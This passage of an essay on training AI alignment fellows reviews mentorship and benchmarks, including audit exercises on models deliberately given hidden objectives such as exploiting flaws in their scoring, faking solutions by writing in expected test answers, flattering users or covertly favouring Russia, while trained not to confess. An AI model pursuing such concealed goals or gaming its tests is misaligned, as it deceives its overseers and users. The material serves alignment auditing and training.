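| Show and Tell | Makes these decisions and explains them aloud | Runs the experiment, and guesses each decision before hearing it |
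| Active Help | Offers two or three possible experiments | Chooses one, says why, and drafts the conclusion |
| Passive Help | Looks for flaws in the plan before it runs | Proposes the question, the plan and when to stop |
| Supervision Only | Checks the finished result and the raw data | Runs the project, and recognises when to ask for help |

Take the researcher whose model had become less willing to admit its mistakes. At the first level, her mentor reads some of the fifty conversations with her, finds that the script has miscounted a few apologies, and explains why he wants to fix that first. At the second level, he asks whether she would rather test the same model on 500 new conversations or train a second model from a different random start. She should see that more conversations can only show whether this model has changed, while a second model can show whether the training tends to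 cause the change.

At the third level, the trainee brings her mentor a plan to train three more models and drop the question if fewer than two of them show the effect. He points out only that all three will rely on the same scoring script. At the last level, she does all this without him and comes back when one model shows a large effect and the other two show none.

A fellow can be at different levels for different parts of a project, as George's residents sometimes are for parts of an operation. A strong programmer might run experiments without help but still need her mentor to choose the question. Nanda and Wentworth both advise beginners to start with a mentor choosing the question. The fellow should still write down which question she would have chosen each time, or she will finish the fellowship without having practised choosing.

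The attending's power to take over is harder to replace. A mentor who sees a fellow once a week will usually hear about a bad decision after she has acted on it. Most bad experiments waste only time and computing power, so the mentor can limit the damage by agreeing with her in advance on a budget, a result that would make her stop, and a date to look at the raw data together. A few mistakes are harder to undo, such as publishing a false result that other people build on, or giving an AI agent access to real systems. He should keep a veto over those decisions even at the last level.

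Mentors also lack quick feedback on their judgment of research questions, and more money would not fix this. An attending surgeon recognises the wrong duct because she has seen the right one hundreds of times. A mentor who overrules a fellow's choice of question may be replacing a good idea with a worse one, and neither of them will find out for years. He can base her level for running experiments on whether someone else can reproduce her results. Her level for choosing questions would depend on his opinion, and MATS found that mentors' ratings of separate qualities mostly reflect one overall impression.

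### Annotated records of research

A published paper is a bit like a record of a chess game that keeps only the winner's good moves, while a research log can also keep the failed experiments and the reasons for trying them. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists a research journal that Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published in 2023. In Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos*, interpretability researchers recorded informal talks about their early ideas for colleagues elsewhere and warned viewers to expect errors. They later published more polished work that superseded the first videos, so a learner can watch an early talk, write down which ideas she expects to last, and check her predictions against the later work.

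Someone has to go back through a research log and mark which decisions were mistakes before it can serve as an annotated chess game does. Even then, the log records only the path its writer took. If she dropped a strange result, nobody can say what another month of work on it would have shown.

AI agents leave records without this gap, because people often run several agents on the same task. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for places where two attempts reached the same point and then took different directions, one of which turned out better. They also used single attempts in which an agent took a wrong direction and later corrected itself. They hid everything after each decision and asked AI models to choose between the two directions. Of their 502 questions, 112 came from machine-learning research. This is almost exactly what a chess player does when she covers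 the page. The questions are public, so people could use them too.

Some of the questions would make poor exercises, however. On average, 14 models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the record already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% of the time when only substantial later work showed which direction was better. (Guessing would score 25%, because a model had to choose correctly twice, once with the options in each order.) More reasoning made no difference for the two models that Pan and colleagues tested this way. Perhaps nobody could have known the answers to some of the hardest questions at the time. A learner who practices on those may learn patterns that aren't real, so a mentor should start with decisions where the record contained a clue.

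Pan and colleagues also trained a model on judgments from a teacher model that had seen the outcomes. The trained model then chose better on tasks it hadn't seen. This is encouraging, but they did not try the method with human learners.

### How well experts predict results

Guessing a result before reading it is useful practice only if results are predictable, and a mentor's guesses are worth copying only if they are usually right. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested 25 language model researchers on 45 pairs of ideas. The ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting a model to ignore its safety training. Five researchers read descriptions of each pair and guessed which idea had done better in published experiments. The majority was right about 22 pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the answers of whoever scored best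 on each topic raises this to 60%, but some of that is luck.

The researchers barely agreed with each other either. Each voted with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. A fellow who spent twelve weeks learning to predict one of these experts might have learned little more than that expert's personal preferences.

The test was small and somewhat unfair to the experts, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. A mentor who knows a fellow's code and data should do better. The pairs also contained patterns that could be learned. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and let it look up older papers, and its accuracy on newer pairs rose from about chance to 77%. On the 45 pairs the experts judged, it scored 64.4%. At nine minutes each, a person would need 900 hours to work through those 6,000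 pairs, nearly twice the length of the main MATS programme. Correcting a particular bias might take fewer pairs. The experts often favoured mathematically complicated ideas that turned out not to work, and a learner might notice that habit in herself after a few dozen scored guesses.

Bansal and colleagues have released a set of such exercises, made up of 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program and the result of each. The best of five AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of the ideas, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the actual score changes. All five models underestimated the biggest changes. There are no human scores for comparison, but a learner could check whether she underestimates them too.

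She should also record how sure she is of each prediction. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that human experts correctly predicted about 20% of results in the natural sciences, but their accuracy was 80% on the results they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered least predictable. These experts therefore knew fairly well which experiments they needed to run, which is very useful when each experiment takes a week.

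Judgments about alignment proposals that nobody has carried out are harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key for 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. They estimate that human researchers agree with the key 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI model Claude Fable 5. To get that much agreement, they had the researchers discuss their differences and revise their scores, and they kept only strongly held preferences. A high score on these pairs would show only that a fellow agrees with experienced researchers.

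It would be worth adopting the practice of having two mentors score a proposal separately and then argue about it in front of a trainee, because she hears reasons that a single mentor might never have had to give.

### Models with a planted objective

In the 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it. This exercise is an alignment problem with a known answer, and it is much closer to a fellow's real work than predicting scores in a competition.

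*AuditBench* provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. A learner could spend a day on one model, write down her best explanation and her evidence, and then check the answer key. If she was wrong, she would go back through her notes to see whether she had missed the evidence or misread it.

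The AI agent that Sheshadri and colleagues used as an investigator often misread the evidence it found. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. One of the investigator's tools picked up signs of programming-contest formats inside the model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the model was flattering the user. A mentor could use both cases to teach the difference between finding a clue and knowing what it means.

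The exercise also carries a risk, because a fellow who practised only on easier models would come to trust tools that could mislead her on harder ones. With ordinary chat alone, the AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, and with the best additional tool it did so in 58.0%. Most of the improvement came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, nine of the twelve tools made the investigator less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future models will resemble, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

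A fellow who knows that every model has something planted in it will learn to keep looking until she finds something. Her mentor should include some models with nothing planted, so that she can practise concluding that she has found no problem. These are an imperfect control because the original model has quirks of its own, and she might find a real one that would be wrong under the answer key.

Each puzzle works only once per person, and anyone can read the list of 14 behaviours. But Sheshadri and colleagues released their method for making the models, so mentors can plant new behaviours. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training, so a fellow who finds all ten of ten planted behaviours may still miss one that arose naturally.

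### Choosing experiments on a budget

A fellow also has to decide which experiment to run next, with limited time and computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming, in both people and AI models. The researcher, whether a person or a model, could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip and was scored on data that the researcher never saw.

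Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), typically needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

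The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling whether a result meant anything. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who did best began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random start. People also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in one experiment and so rarely gave up on an idea partway through. A mentor could explain both habits in a minute, then check whether a fellow keeps to them when excited about a result.

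A fellow could take the same test as practice. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, so a programme would have to build its own. They estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and build, which is manageable for a programme that would use it for years. At their price of $2.50 an hour, the computing for one attempt costs $100, plus the cost of the agent that writes the code. In their set-up, an AI monitor reads each experiment before the agent starts on it. A mentor could do this instead and stop a bad experiment before it runs, which is about as close as research gets to an attending surgeon supervising an operation.

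Afterwards the fellow could compare her decisions with those of an expert and of Opus 5.5, as a chess player compares her moves with an engine's. She should make her own choices first, because the chess students who could ask for solutions at any time learned much less. Mentors could take the test too, and those who did well would have shown that they are expert at choosing experiments.

Real alignment projects seldom come with a score, so Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never tried this version. The models had to create their own measures of progress, and those that Opus 4.5 made from its own training data often predicted the real score poorly. A fellow could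 begin with the score visible and later work without it, while her mentor keeps the scoring method. This would be closer to her real job, and she could still check her own measure against the real score at the end.

### Choosing the problem

These exercises mostly train what *TastyBench* calls "tactical taste", or deciding how to solve a problem that someone else has chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure how well anyone picks problems worth solving.

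*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problems. It gave AI models the research literature up to 2025, asked for proposals, and scored these by how closely they matched what researchers in the same field published in 2026. A learner could try the same exercise, but she would be practising predicting what other people will work on. Someone who predicted in 2021 that interpretability researchers would spend years untangling networks would have scored very well, even though, if Cammarata is right about those networks, the work was not a good use of those years.

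Practice with experiments probably helps somewhat with choosing problems, because a researcher who can tell early that a result is noise has more time to try other questions. But a researcher can have one skill without the other, as Weber's case shows. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators wrote that it's unclear how far improving at one hard-to-check kind of research judgment carries over to other kinds. That comment was about AI models, and there is even less evidence about people.

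None of these studies trained people on such exercises and then tracked whether they chose better problems. A programme could begin to test this by giving half its fellows the exercises and asking all of them to record which problems they would pursue and why. It could score some of those choices within a year or two. If a problem concerns systems far more capable than today's, the programme may not be able to score the choice in time to help train anyone, or may never be able to.
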